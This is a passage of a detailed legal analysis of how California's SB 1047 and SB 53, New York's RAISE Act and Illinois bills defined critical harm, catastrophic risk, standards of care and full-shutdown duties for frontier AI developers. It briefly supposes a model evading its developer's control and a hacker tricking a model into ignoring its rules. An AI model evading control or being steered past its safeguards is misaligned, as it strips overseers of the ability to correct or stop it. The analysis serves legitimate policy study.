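The second row is the most surprising, since a bill about extreme risks excluded a $5 billion cyberattack because people were in charge of it.

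An earlier New York State Senate print, 6953-A, was stricter on developers. It required only that human intervention be "limited", much as California's text did, and it also counted harm from a developer's "creation" of a model. The final print kept use, storage and release but dropped creation, so training a model was no longer enough by itself to make a developer responsible for later harm.

The largest change concerned harm caused by another person. Under the earlier print, a developer was responsible if its activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely" for that person to cause the harm. Under the final print, the developer was responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor in the harm, better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced it, and the other person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence"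 of the developer's activities.

Suppose a terrorist follows a released model's instructions and makes a gas that kills 150 people. Under the earlier print, the state would have to show that the model made the attack substantially easier. Under the final print, it would also have to show that such an attack was a probable consequence of releasing the model. A developer could plausibly reply that mass murder, though possible, is never a probable consequence of a release. The Act would have banned any deployment that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the new wording also weakened the developer's duty before any harm occurred. The two prints don't show who asked for the change.

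### Illinois SB 3444 and the term as a shield

In February 2026 Senator Bill Cunningham introduced an Illinois bill, separate from SB 315, that used almost the same definition to limit developers' liability. The bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would exempt a developer from liability for critical harms if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly, had published and followed a safety protocol, and had published a transparency report. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* described OpenAI's support for the bill as a notable shift for a company that had mostly resisted restrictive bills.

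This meant that a broader definition of critical harm would give developers more protection under Illinois's SB 3444, whereas under SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act it gave them more duties. The Illinois definition differed from New York's in two ways that would have favoured developers. It included crimes of ordinary negligence, while New York's referred to crimes requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. It also left out New York's conditions about harm inflicted by another person.

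The threshold would also have had a strange result. A developer that had met the conditions would have been immune if a weapon made with its model's help killed 100 people, but subject to the ordinary rules of liability if the weapon killed 99, injured nobody else and did less than $1 billion of damage.

The bill has stalled. It went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, the day after the Senate passed SB 315, and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page lists no action since.

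## Catastrophic risk: the harm defined in the enacted state laws

SB 53's drafters replaced SB 1047's term "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk", after first trying "critical risk". New York and Illinois adopted the new term in 2026. It covers a similar group of disasters, but the duties attached to it are much lighter. SB 1047 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The enacted laws require the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and each company decides how much risk is acceptable.

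### From July to September 2025

In the July and September texts, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a model will "materially contribute" to harm that exceeds a certain size and comes about in one of a few listed ways. Until September, the text called each item on the list a "dangerous capability", and harm counted only if it involved one.

The July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection contains both the 8 July text and the amendments printed on 17 July. No new version appeared in August, so anyone lobbying that month was objecting to the 17 July text. The last column of the table gives the enacted wording, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

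| | 8 July | 17 July, current through August | 5 September, enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Damage | More than $1 billion, to "rights in money or property" | More than $1 billion, to tangible or intangible property | The same, without lost share value |
| Events | A "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | The same | A single incident |
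| Weapons | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | The same | The same |
| Cyberattacks | The model can "conduct or assist in" one | The same | The model carries one out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
| Crimes by the model | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with limited human intervention | The same four crimes, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision |
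| Loss of control | The model can evade its developer's or user's control | The same | The model evades that control |
| Exclusions | None | None | Public information; lawful federal activity; harm from combined software to which the model did not materially contribute |

Lowering the casualty threshold widened the definition of catastrophic risk. Staff summarised the new threshold as "more than 50 deaths", but the text also counts serious injuries, so an attack that seriously injures 51 people and kills nobody would meet the casualty threshold. The committee explained its July amendments on revenue, audits and penalties at length but gave no reason for halving the casualty figure.

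Removing "scheme, or course of conduct" narrowed the term. Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, steals $600,000 from each of 2,000 companies over six months, for a total of $1.2 billion. Under the July text, the thefts would have counted together as one scheme. Under the enacted text, the state would have to argue that they are a single incident, a term the law doesn't define. That argument would be easier if all the thefts happened in one night.

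Folding "dangerous capability" into "catastrophic risk" removed a duty. The 17 July text required developers to publish the thresholds they used to decide whether a model had reached a dangerous capability, and to report whether it had. The definition of dangerous capability set no minimum level of harm, so it included the ability to assist in any cyberattack, however small. The enacted law covers only capabilities "that could pose a catastrophic risk", so a developer does not have to publish a threshold for hacking skills that could cause, say, $50 million of damage.

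Some commentary describes the text as it stood before the September amendments. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* treats dangerous capabilities and the Attorney General's power to redefine a large developer as part of the Act, but the amendments removed both.

### A hacker with help and an agent alone

The change to the cyberattack category probably matters most. Suppose a cyberattack on a hospital group disables equipment and kills 60 people, with no other serious injuries and less than $1 billion of damage. In one case, a person plans and directs the attack, and a model helps by finding flaws in the software and writing the code. In the other, an agent does all of this without supervision.

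The table shows whether the risk of each attack counts as a catastrophic risk, assuming the developer could foresee it and the model contributed materially. It also includes two other cases for comparison.

| Attack | 8 July | 17 July | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person directs the hospital attack with a model's help; 60 die | Out | In | Out |
| An unsupervised agent carries out the hospital attack; 60 die | Out | In | In |
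| A person directs a larger attack with a model's help; 120 die | In | In | Out |
| A person makes nerve gas with a model's expert-level help; 60 die | Out | In | In |

Only the 17 July text covers both hospital attacks. The 8 July text covers neither, because 60 deaths are too few. The enacted text does not cover an attack directed by a person, no matter how many people it kills.

The enacted law therefore requires a developer to plan for a terrorist asking its model how to make a nerve agent, but not for a terrorist asking it how to break into a hospital network, however expert the model's help is.

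The other categories are unlikely to cover this case. Even if the hacker had tricked the model into ignoring its developer's rules, the state would probably struggle to argue that the model had evaded its developer's control, because the hacker got around the rules and the model did what the hacker asked. SB 53 also lacks SB 1047's catch-all category for comparable harms.

Many real attacks would fall between the two cases. A person might choose the target, start the agent and check on it twice during a nine-hour attack. The law doesn't define "meaningful", so it is unclear whether that would count as meaningful oversight. The July crime category required only that human intervention be "limited", and this attack would probably have met that requirement.

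The text also doesn't specify whose oversight counts. A criminal who watches an agent's every step is a human supervising it, so the definition excludes the attack but would cover the same attack if the criminal left the agent unsupervised. A court could avoid this by reading "oversight" as supervision by someone trying to prevent harm. But the phrase seems meant to separate what a model does by itself from what a person does with it, and on that reading the criminal's supervision counts as oversight.

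There was a decent case for changing the July wording, because its "dangerous capability" test excluded almost nothing. Any competent coding model can assist in a cyberattack, if only by correcting a hacker's mistakes, so only the size of the harm and the word "materially" limited the definition. But the drafters could have made a smaller change by applying the phrase "expert-level assistance", already used in the weapons category, to cyberattacks too. That would have excluded a model that only corrects mistakes while still covering one that finds an unknown flaw in a hospital's systems.

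Officials kept describing the broader definition after it was narrowed. In its September analysis, the same committee justified the definition partly on the grounds that a frontier model can help a person by writing the code for a virus or malware. Staff had written nearly the same passage in July, when the definition still covered such help.

Wiener did something similar at the hearing on 11 September 2025, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). When Assemblymember Diane Dixon asked for the worst scenario the bill addressed, his examples included models that could make it easier to bring down the banks or the power supply. Under the text before the committee, a model that only made this easier for a person did not pose a catastrophic risk. Wiener was answering off the cuff, and he allowed that another of his examples,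 a chatbot encouraging a child's suicide, might fall outside the definitions. Still, no speaker mentioned the new condition on cyberattacks.

### Share prices, public information and the government

The exclusion for lost share value fixed a fairly obvious problem in the July wording, which defined property as "tangible or intangible". Shares are intangible property. If a company worth $100 billion suffered a minor cyberattack and its shares fell by just over 1%, investors would have lost more than $1 billion, and on a literal reading the attack could have counted as a catastrophe. The enacted law still counts other intangible losses, such as stolen cryptocurrency. It would presumably count the theft of the shares themselves, because the owner has then lost the property as well as its value.

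SB 53's exclusion for public information revived an idea from SB 1047 in different words. It covers information that the public can already find, "in a substantially similar form", somewhere other than in a foundation model's output. The exclusion applies if a single obscure paper contains a whole weapon method, but not if a model assembles the method from forty such papers, because the assembled method isn't available elsewhere in a similar form. SB 53 doesn't include the test in SB 1047's final text, which was whether an ordinary person could reasonably get the information. A court might have held that a specialist paper failed that test.

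This exclusion follows advice from Newsom's expert group, which the committee quoted in both analyses. The experts wanted legislators to focus on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what earlier technologies such as search engines already posed. That reasoning supports leaving out instructions anyone can look up, but not expert help for human hackers, since a search engine cannot examine a hospital's software and write an attack on it.

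The third exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government, so a developer need not treat the U.S. military's lawful use of its model as a catastrophic risk. The exclusion doesn't mention state police or foreign governments. An unlawful federal operation would still count, which could require a developer to predict whether its government customer will break the law.

### How far the changes can be traced to lobbying

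On 21 August 2025 the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group whose members included Microsoft and OpenAI, wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, opposing the bill. Its letter, *Senate Bill 53* (2025), quoted both definitions in full and called them unworkable. BSA objected in particular that "materially contribute," "assist in" a cyberattack and "evade" control were too broad, and that "materially contribute" was perhaps impossible to determine. It argued that, together, the definitions gave developers no measurable threshold for assessing a model.

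The complaint about measurement is partly valid. A company can test whether a model finds software flaws, but it can't measure in advance how much the model would contribute to a future attack by a stranger. However, the bill required developers to choose and publish their own thresholds, not to make that measurement. A more precise statutory test would have given them less freedom to choose.

Two weeks later, "assist in" was gone, but "materially contribute" and the category for evading control remained. The Business Software Alliance had offered no replacement wording, so the new condition about human oversight came from elsewhere, possibly New York's RAISE Act. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 already required "no meaningful human intervention" for crimes committed by a model, and the California committee's staff compared the two bills in both of their analyses.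 However, similar wording is weak evidence of copying.

Chamber of Progress, another opponent, was probably responding to an earlier draft, so its letter can't explain the September wording. In the letter, quoted in the Assembly floor analysis of the 2 September text, the group called the definition vague and objected to the phrase "materially likely", which wasn't in the definition BSA quoted in August. It also objected to a $100 million compute-cost threshold, although the bill's financial test was by then $500 million in annual revenue.

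| Change | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Casualty figure cut from 100 to 50 | A committee amendment with no stated reason; BSA quoted the figure without objecting | No link to opponents |
| "Dangerous capability" absorbed | The committee named it among changes made "to address opposition concerns" | Attributed |
| Exclusions for public information, share value and federal activity | The committee named all three in the same list | Attributed |
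| "Assist in" removed | BSA objected to the phrase two weeks earlier | Requested |
| Human-oversight condition added to cyberattacks | The committee's list mentions only the narrowing of "various definitions"; New York had similar wording | Attributed only in general terms |
| "Scheme, or course of conduct" removed | The same general entry; BSA quoted the phrase without objecting | Attributed only in general terms |

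SB 53 exempts national security operations and omits the catch-all category, two changes that Anthropic had requested for SB 1047 without success. San Francisco Public Press reported that Anthropic gave technical assistance on SB 53 and that Wiener held discussions with TechNet, a trade group. Anthropic therefore plausibly influenced both changes, though any government lawyer might have suggested the exemption.

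The governor's staff also took part. Wiener told the September hearing that he had worked "intensively with stakeholders including the administration" before amending the bill. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the sponsors, said the last amendments came from negotiations with both stakeholders and the administration. Newsom had vetoed the previous bill, so his staff had at least as much bargaining power as any trade association. The committee's phrase "to address opposition concerns" doesn't distinguish concerns that opponents raised directly from those that reached Wiener through the governor's office.

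The Chamber of Commerce and its allies still objected after the changes, but in the extracts that the committee printed, their objections had shifted to developer size, trade secrets and penalties. They mentioned catastrophic risk mainly in connection with whistleblowers, where they called the terms "inherently subjective".

### What a developer has to do about a catastrophic risk

SB 53 uses its definition of catastrophic risk mainly to set what a developer's "frontier AI framework" must cover. Every large frontier developer must publish this framework, which contains its written procedures for assessing, managing and reducing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, what it does when a model reaches one, and how it considers these results before release. The company must then follow the framework, and each violation carries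 a penalty of up to $1 million.

No provision sets a maximum level of risk. Suppose a company's tests suggest a 2% chance that a new model will help someone kill more than 50 people with a biological weapon. If the company's framework prohibits releasing such a model, releasing it breaks the law. If the framework allows release at any risk below 5%, the company can release the model as long as it publishes a summary of the assessment and its result. Under SB 1047, the state could have argued that a 2% chance was unreasonable whatever the company's documents allowed.

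This was more explicit in the 8 July text, which required a developer to publish its reasons for deploying a model "if the deployment would pose a catastrophic risk". That wording implied that some developers would deploy such models. The committee extended the duty to every new model covered by the developer's safety protocol, and the September amendments removed it. A company must now summarise its risk assessments but need not explain why it released a model despite the risks.

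The definition determines what the framework must cover, so a company can leave out human-directed cyberattacks. The law's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk has the same limit. A company that falsely claimed its model could not help a hacker attack a hospital might violate consumer protection law, but probably not this part of SB 53. Developers may well cover such attacks voluntarily, and a company must keep any commitment it includes in its framework.

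SB 53 has a second, wider definition for whistleblowers. It lists the same harms but covers any foundation model from a frontier developer, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Wiener told the hearing that the wider scope was deliberate. If a smaller model could help someone make a nerve agent, the developer need not mention the model in its framework, but the law protects a safety employee who reports the danger to the Attorney General.

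That protection became narrower in other ways. The July version covered employees and contractors with reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities posed a catastrophic risk. The enacted version covers only employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe there is a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk.

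The term also limits cities and counties, because SB 53 overrides local laws specifically about frontier developers' "management of catastrophic risk". If "catastrophic risk" has its defined meaning there, the September narrowing left local governments a little more room. A city could argue that an ordinance on AI help for human hackers doesn't concern catastrophic risk. The trade associations probably didn't want this.

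### New York and Illinois

In October 2025, while the RAISE Act was waiting for Governor Hochul's signature, MultiState (2025) predicted that she might negotiate amendments to bring the act closer to SB 53. MultiState suggested that matching laws would help answer the complaint that states were creating a patchwork of rules. The prediction was roughly right, and the chapter amendment of March 2026 replaced "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk".

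New York's term became broader in some respects. The casualty threshold fell from at least 100 people to more than 50, so a gas attack that kills 60 people now counts. An attack by another person no longer has to be a probable consequence of the developer's activities. California's definition requires only a foreseeable and material risk, which is much easier to show, and adds loss of control as a separate category. Neither New York's first definition nor the new one covers cyberattacks directed by people.

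But the amendment also lightened the duty attached to the term by removing the ban on deploying unreasonably risky models. A large developer now has to write about a wider range of disasters and can release a model under whatever limits it sets for itself.

Illinois adopted the term "catastrophic risk" in May 2026 in SB 315, under which auditors check whether a company has followed its own framework. The definition therefore also limits what the audit has to cover. If a framework lawfully leaves out human hackers, the auditor has no duty to ask how the company deals with them.

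Correcting the cyberattack category everywhere would now take legislation in three states. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this review does not cover "catastrophic risk".

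## Reasonable assurance and reasonable care: how safe a model had to be

SB 1047 listed the disasters that developers had to guard against and set a standard for how well they had to do it. Between March and August 2024, that standard changed from ruling out a possibility to giving "reasonable assurance", and then to taking "reasonable care". The laws that California, New York and Illinois later enacted set no such standard, so each large developer chooses its own.

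### A prediction made before training

The March text of SB 1047 required developers to determine, before training a covered model, whether they could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, they had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability, or would come close to having one after allowing for a margin of safety and later modifications. A hazardous capability was the ability to help cause one of the listed disasters.

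A developer that made this finding had to explain its basis to the Frontier Model Division in a certificate signed under penalty of perjury. It was then exempt from most of the bill's other duties. Before training began, a developer that could not make the finding had to secure the model against theft, prepare to shut it down and write a safety protocol. It also could not train the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would be used to cause a critical harm.

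A developer could make the determination more easily if its model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks, and be no more capable in general, than a model that already had one. Usually, only companies trying to surpass the strongest model with a determination would have needed to justify theirs without relying on an earlier one.

The threat of perjury applied only to swearing to something one knew to be false, so an honest prediction that turned out wrong was not a crime. The bill also excused a good-faith error if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied with the other duties. The bill did not excuse an unreasonable determination, such as one that ignored a danger another company had already found in a comparable model.

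### The limited duty exemption

In April the drafters renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption". The 16 April print of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) also changed "shall" to "may", so a developer could choose whether to seek the exemption. The wording of the test for the exemption stayed almost the same. The trade associations opposing the bill dismissed the changes as a change of terminology.

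They were nearly right. A company that ignored the question would have violated the March text but not the April one, though it still owed the full set of duties and so gained very little from the change. The same amendments made one substantive change, to the "covered guidance" that a developer seeking the exemption had to follow. This had included practices recognised by experts in universities and nonprofits. The April text removed those and kept federal and state guidance and the practices of other developers.

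The Chamber of Commerce had attacked the determination from the start. The day after a Senate hearing on 2 April, CalChamber (2024), the Chamber's news service, called the bill's requirements "confusing and infeasible". In its catch-22 argument, the Chamber's coalition assumed that a developer could not train a model until it had made the determination.

Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee disagreed. They said the bill required a developer to determine *whether* it could make the finding, and they expected that most developers could not. Those developers could still train their models under the bill's protections, test the finished models and then try again. The staff's reading was better, because making the finding exempted a developer from some duties but was not required for training.

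In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection sided with the Chamber and removed the exemption. Its staff also reasoned that since the bill treated models above a certain size as inherently risky, it made little sense to exempt some of them completely.

Removing the exemption made every covered model subject to the duties, including models that hardly anyone would think dangerous. For example, the developer of a very large model that only forecasts the weather could probably have certified under the April text that the model lacked hazardous capabilities, and would then have had few other duties. Under the June text, the same developer would have had to write a safety protocol, assess the risk of critical harm and, from 2028, pay for an audit.

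Part of the Chamber's complaint still applied after June, because the protocol had to identify, before training, specific tests that would be good enough. Anthropic objected in July that training could last several months, so a developer could not realistically list every test in advance. The August amendments required a developer to have only a testing procedure before training, and to record the specific tests and their results before release.

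### From assurance to care

By 5 June, "reasonable assurance" had replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" in the exemption. Once the exemption was gone, the phrase applied to the developer's safety protocol, which had to provide reasonable assurance that a developer following it would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protocol's tests had to provide the same assurance.

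The bill defined reasonable assurance only by stating that it "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". It did not specify how far below practical certainty a developer's assurance could fall. Accountants use the same phrase for the high but not absolute confidence that an audit should give, and a court might have adopted that meaning.

Anthropic cited the phrase in its July letter as an example of the state setting standards too early. The company had spent months writing its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. It feared that the state would be wrong about which measures prevent catastrophes. It proposed that companies publish protocols, without the state prescribing what they contain. If a catastrophe happened, the quality of a company's protocol would help decide whether it had exercised "reasonable care".

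The August amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout. Anthropic had asked for this change in its letter, which used the new phrase. Calvin, writing for one of the sponsors, said the change was made because models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm.

The enrolled print of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) lists four considerations for judging whether a developer took reasonable care:

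- the quality of its safety protocol
- how faithfully it followed the protocol
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of comparably powerful models
- how rigorously it investigated and managed the risk of critical harm

Anthropic had asked for the first of these, but the list predated its letter. The April text required the Frontier Model Division to draft model jury instructions covering much the same points, and the state's judicial council could choose whether to adopt them. The August text put the points in the proposed statute itself, though as considerations that were "relevant but not conclusive".

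### When the tests are inconclusive

The two standards differ most when a developer has tested a model and still does not know whether it is dangerous. For example, a company might ask 20 volunteers with no training in chemistry to plan the production of a nerve agent, and let ten of them use its new model. Experts might then judge that four of the ten with the model produced a workable plan, compared with two of the ten without it.

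The result looks worrying but is weak evidence. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the model's favour about 31% of the time. A trial with 200 people would produce clearer evidence but cost $20 million, including sales lost by delaying the release.

Under reasonable assurance, the company's tests must be sufficient to provide assurance that the model does not pose an unreasonable risk, and these tests are not sufficient. The company must either run the larger trial or add safeguards strong enough that the trial's result would no longer matter much. It does not have to prove the model harmless, because the definition rules out requiring practical certainty.

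Under reasonable care, the test is whether a careful developer would have run the larger trial. One way to think about this, associated with the American judge Learned Hand, is to compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent. Skipping the precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, L is the size of the harm and P is the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of that harm. The trial costs $20 million. If an attack would do $10 billion of harm, the company should run the trial if doing so would lower the chance of an attack by more than 0.2 percentage points, or 1 in 500. (The trial lowers the chance because the company would add safeguards after a bad result.)

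Nobody can estimate the probability of harm very well for a new model, so a court would probably have relied heavily on comparing the company with other developers. If every rival had released similar models after trials with 20 people, the company would have had a good defence, though not a certain one, because a whole industry can be careless.

Inconclusive safety tests count against the developer under a reasonable assurance standard, but under reasonable care they do so only if a careful developer would have found out more.

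### Whether the duty became weaker

Some supporters of the bill thought the August changes had severely weakened it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, wrote that the state could now use the bill only after something really bad had happened. He thought it no longer protected the public against obvious negligence that might lead to great harm.

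Others thought very little had changed. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* argued that AI developers already owed reasonable care under existing tort law, so the bill largely clarified what that meant for the most advanced models. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. The Accountable AI newsletter's *SB 1047: AI Safety Regulation Gets Real* treated "reasonable assurance" and "reasonable care" as practically equivalent. It agreed with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that nobody can be certain a frontier model cannot enable critical harm, but replied that the bill had never required certainty.

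Opponents of the bill were not satisfied either. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz called the amendments "window dressing", according to the news site SC Media. Dane Grace, a manager at a cybersecurity company, asked who would judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care. Under the bill, a court would decide, with annual reports from auditors as evidence. Negligence law usually works this way, but it gives a company less guidance in advance than a list of required tests would.

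Replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" did weaken the duty, though by less than Marcus suggested. Assurance concerns the model, while care concerns the developer's conduct, so a developer could take reasonable care and still know too little about its model to give assurance that it was safe. A court might have narrowed this gap by accepting whatever assurance a reasonable developer would have thought enough. Even if the bill only restated the ordinary negligence standard, it would have applied that standard earlier. Victims usually sue for negligence after an injury, but SB 1047 would have required developers to take care, and to document it, before anyone was hurt.

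Gabriel Weil (2024) argued in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* that the creators of frontier models should instead be strictly liable for the harm their models cause, which means paying for it however careful they had been. A company facing strict liability could not defend itself by pointing to its rivals' 20-person trials. It would have to decide whether the larger trial was worth $20 million to the company itself. But a large enough disaster would bankrupt the company, so it would have less reason to prevent one than the size of the harm would justify.

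### The ban on release

Separately from the duty of care, SB 1047 prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Until June, the bill required them to "refrain" from doing so. This worried the Assembly committee's staff, who had looked up "refrain" in Merriam-Webster and found a mention of resisting "a passing impulse". A court would probably have read the word as a prohibition, but the wording was easy to change, and the June text used "shall not".

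In the same rewrite, the committee also removed a ban on *training* a model if an unreasonable risk remained. It replaced the ban with a duty to take "other reasonable measures" to prevent unreasonable risks. A company that expected its next model to be too dangerous to release could now train it with adequate protections in place.

The August amendments then extended the ban, which in the June text covered only commercial or public use, to every use except training, reasonable evaluation and complying with the law. Only the enrolled text would have applied to a company that kept a dangerous model private but used it to write in-house software. The exception for evaluation also dealt with one of Anthropic's smaller complaints, that the bill might stop outside experts from testing an untested model.

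The bill never defined "unreasonable". A court would presumably have weighed how likely and how severe the harm was against the model's benefits and the cost of making it safer. In April, Senate staff had noticed that so many definitions and standards used some form of "reasonable" that the bill might be hard to interpret. Wiener agreed to keep working on it.

The ban depended on the risk a model posed, not on how hard the developer had tried to reduce it. A company that tested as thoroughly as anyone in the industry could still be forbidden to release its model if it found a serious danger it could not fix. Commentators who treated reasonable care as the bill's whole standard left this out, including Zvi, who remarked that nobody would have to "prove" anything.

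### Penalties before harm

The August amendments also changed what the state could do to a developer that had broken the rules but had not yet hurt anyone. Under the April text, even if no harm had occurred, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones. An injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) was available only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

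The enrolled text roughly reversed this. The main penalty, now based on the cost of the model's training compute, applied only if a developer's violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The text dropped the explicit condition on injunctions, though Calvin pointed out that California courts already grant them only against wrongs that threaten irreparable injury. In its August letter, Anthropic still called the injunction power "a vector for overreach", because the Attorney General could use it to enforce the entire bill before any harm occurred. Marcus's claim that the state could act only after a disaster was therefore too strong.

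Anthropic had asked for limits on enforcement before harm, but the enrolled bill restricted penalties more than the company had proposed. Anthropic wanted the state to keep the power to act against a developer that failed to publish or implement a protocol, or that lied about it. Under the bill, a developer that never wrote a protocol would not have owed the main penalty until someone was hurt or the danger became imminent. Before then, a judge could only have ordered it to write one. By contrast, a cloud company that failed to check its customers' identities could have owed up to $50,000 for a first violation even if no harm followed.

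The amendments also removed the penalty of perjury, which by then applied to certificates of compliance. Anthropic had asked for this too. Developers would instead have submitted statements of compliance, subject to existing law on filing false documents with a public agency.

### How the standard disappeared

New York's RAISE Act included a ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, until the chapter amendment of March 2026 removed it. Newsom signed SB 53 without such a ban, and the law relies on the framework each large developer writes for itself.

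The difference is clearest for a model that is neither harmless nor plainly too dangerous to release. Suppose the company in the earlier example has $600 million in annual revenue and spent $200 million on computing to train its model. It pays for the larger trial and learns that the model does help people plan a chemical attack. It estimates a 1 in 400 chance that someone will use the model to kill more than 100 people in the next year. A filter that blocks risky chemistry questions would cost $8 million a year and reduce the chance to 1 in 4,000. The filter would also annoy some legitimate chemists, and the company would prefer to release the model without it.

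If an attack would again do $10 billion of harm, the filter prevents an expected $22.5 million of harm a year for $8 million, so a careful developer would install it.

| Text | What limits the release | Release without the filter | Release with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, enrolled | Reasonable care over safeguards; no unreasonable risk | Probably unlawful | Probably lawful |
| RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | Appropriate safeguards; no unreasonable risk | Arguable | Probably lawful |
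| SB 53 | The company's own framework | Lawful if the framework allows it | Lawful if the framework allows it |

Under SB 1047, skipping a cheap and effective filter would have looked like a failure of reasonable care and made the remaining risk harder to call reasonable. The Attorney General could have asked a court to stop the release. If the company had released the model and an attack had followed, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $20 million, a tenth of the cost of the training compute, plus damages.

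The first RAISE Act would have given the company a better defence, because another person's attack had to be a probable consequence of the developer's activities, and a 1 in 400 chance is hard to call probable.

Under SB 53, the company can release the model without the filter if its framework allows a 1 in 400 chance. If the company promised in its framework to put a filter on any model like this one, releasing it without one is a violation that carries a penalty even if nobody is hurt. SB 53 is the weaker law, but it is easier to enforce in this respect, because SB 1047 would have imposed no such penalty without harm or an imminent threat.

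SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a strict framework gives a developer more ways to break the law than a loose one does. SB 1047 would have created the opposite incentive, because a protocol worse than those of comparable developers would have counted against the developer in court.

Anthropic had warned of this problem in its August 2024 letter, saying that with transparency alone, developers could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval. It wanted the law to include harder incentives, such as liability for catastrophes. SB 53, which Anthropic backed a year later, requires published plans and penalizes dishonesty, as the company had asked, but does not tie liability to the quality of the plan. If the unfiltered model helped someone carry out an attack, the victims could still sue for negligence under ordinary tort law,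 and would have to show that the developer had failed to take reasonable care.

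## Full shutdown: what a developer had to be able to switch off

SB 1047's duty of care left developers to work out which precautions were worth taking, but the bill also specifically required that, before training a covered model, a developer be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". It did not define "promptly" or list the events that should lead to a shutdown. Each developer had to describe those events in its own safety protocol and then follow the protocol.

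A company that runs a model only on its own servers can easily meet a full shutdown requirement, because its engineers can stop the programs that run the model. The developer of an open-weight model can't stop the copies that other people have downloaded. The definition of "full shutdown" determined whether the developer had to be able to stop those copies, and it went through at least four wordings between February and August 2024.

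### "A person"

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), or SB 1047, defined "full shutdown" from the start. In the 7 February text, the term meant stopping a covered model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer in the "custody, control, or possession of a person", including computers provided remotely by agreement, such as rented servers. The definition had not changed by 16 April.

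The word "person" caused the difficulty because the bill defined it to include individuals, companies and any other nongovernmental organisation. Nearly every computer outside government is in some person's possession, so the bill, read literally, required a developer to be able to stop every copy of its model in private hands. A court would more likely have taken "a person" to mean whoever owed the duty, which would have limited the requirement to machines the developer owned or rented. But a company deciding whether to publish its model's weights could not be sure that a court would read it that way.

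Until June, developers did not need to be able to shut down models that qualified for the limited duty exemption. The problem of downloaded copies therefore mattered mainly for models that did not qualify, which are also the ones most worth being able to stop. Once the exemption was removed, the definition of full shutdown mattered for every covered model.

### The licence exception

By 5 June the drafters had replaced "a person" with the developer of the original model "or a person that operates a computing cluster". Full shutdown no longer covered a copy on a stranger's own small server, but it still covered a copy on a rented machine in a large data centre, because the centre's operator had custody of the machine.

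The 5 June text made an exception for copies like that. A full shutdown did not include stopping a model that people had obtained under a licence that was neither granted "on a discretionary basis" nor separately negotiated. An ordinary open-weight licence fits this description, since anyone who accepts the standard terms can download the model. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* linked the exception to a complaint from open-source supporters that only closed models could meet the shutdown requirement.

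The exception missed some open-weight models. For example, a developer might require people to fill in a form to get the weights, and turn some of them down. The exception does not apply because the developer grants licences at its discretion, but it cannot recall copies any more than other open-weight developers can.

The exception might also have covered models that were easy to switch off. A chatbot company that accepts any paying customer on standard terms could have argued that its customers held this kind of licence, so it did not need to be able to stop a model on its own servers. A court would probably have resisted this argument, because accepting it would have left the duty applying to very few companies.

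### The Chamber's complaint and the committee's answer

The California Chamber of Commerce wrote that developers had to build shutdown capabilities "into their models", "impeding their ability to open-source their models". It called the exclusions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret" and insufficient. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed an extract from the letter that describes a licence "not created by the licensor", where the 5 June text has "granted". This discrepancy lends some support to the complaint that the exclusions were hard to interpret.

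The committee replaced the whole definition. Under its text, printed on 20 June, a full shutdown meant stopping "any of the following":

- the training of a covered model
- a covered model
- all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer

Staff said a developer could now build the shutdown capability into "hardware used to train or run a model, rather than the model itself". They added that the open-source community could "rest easy", because the models it downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

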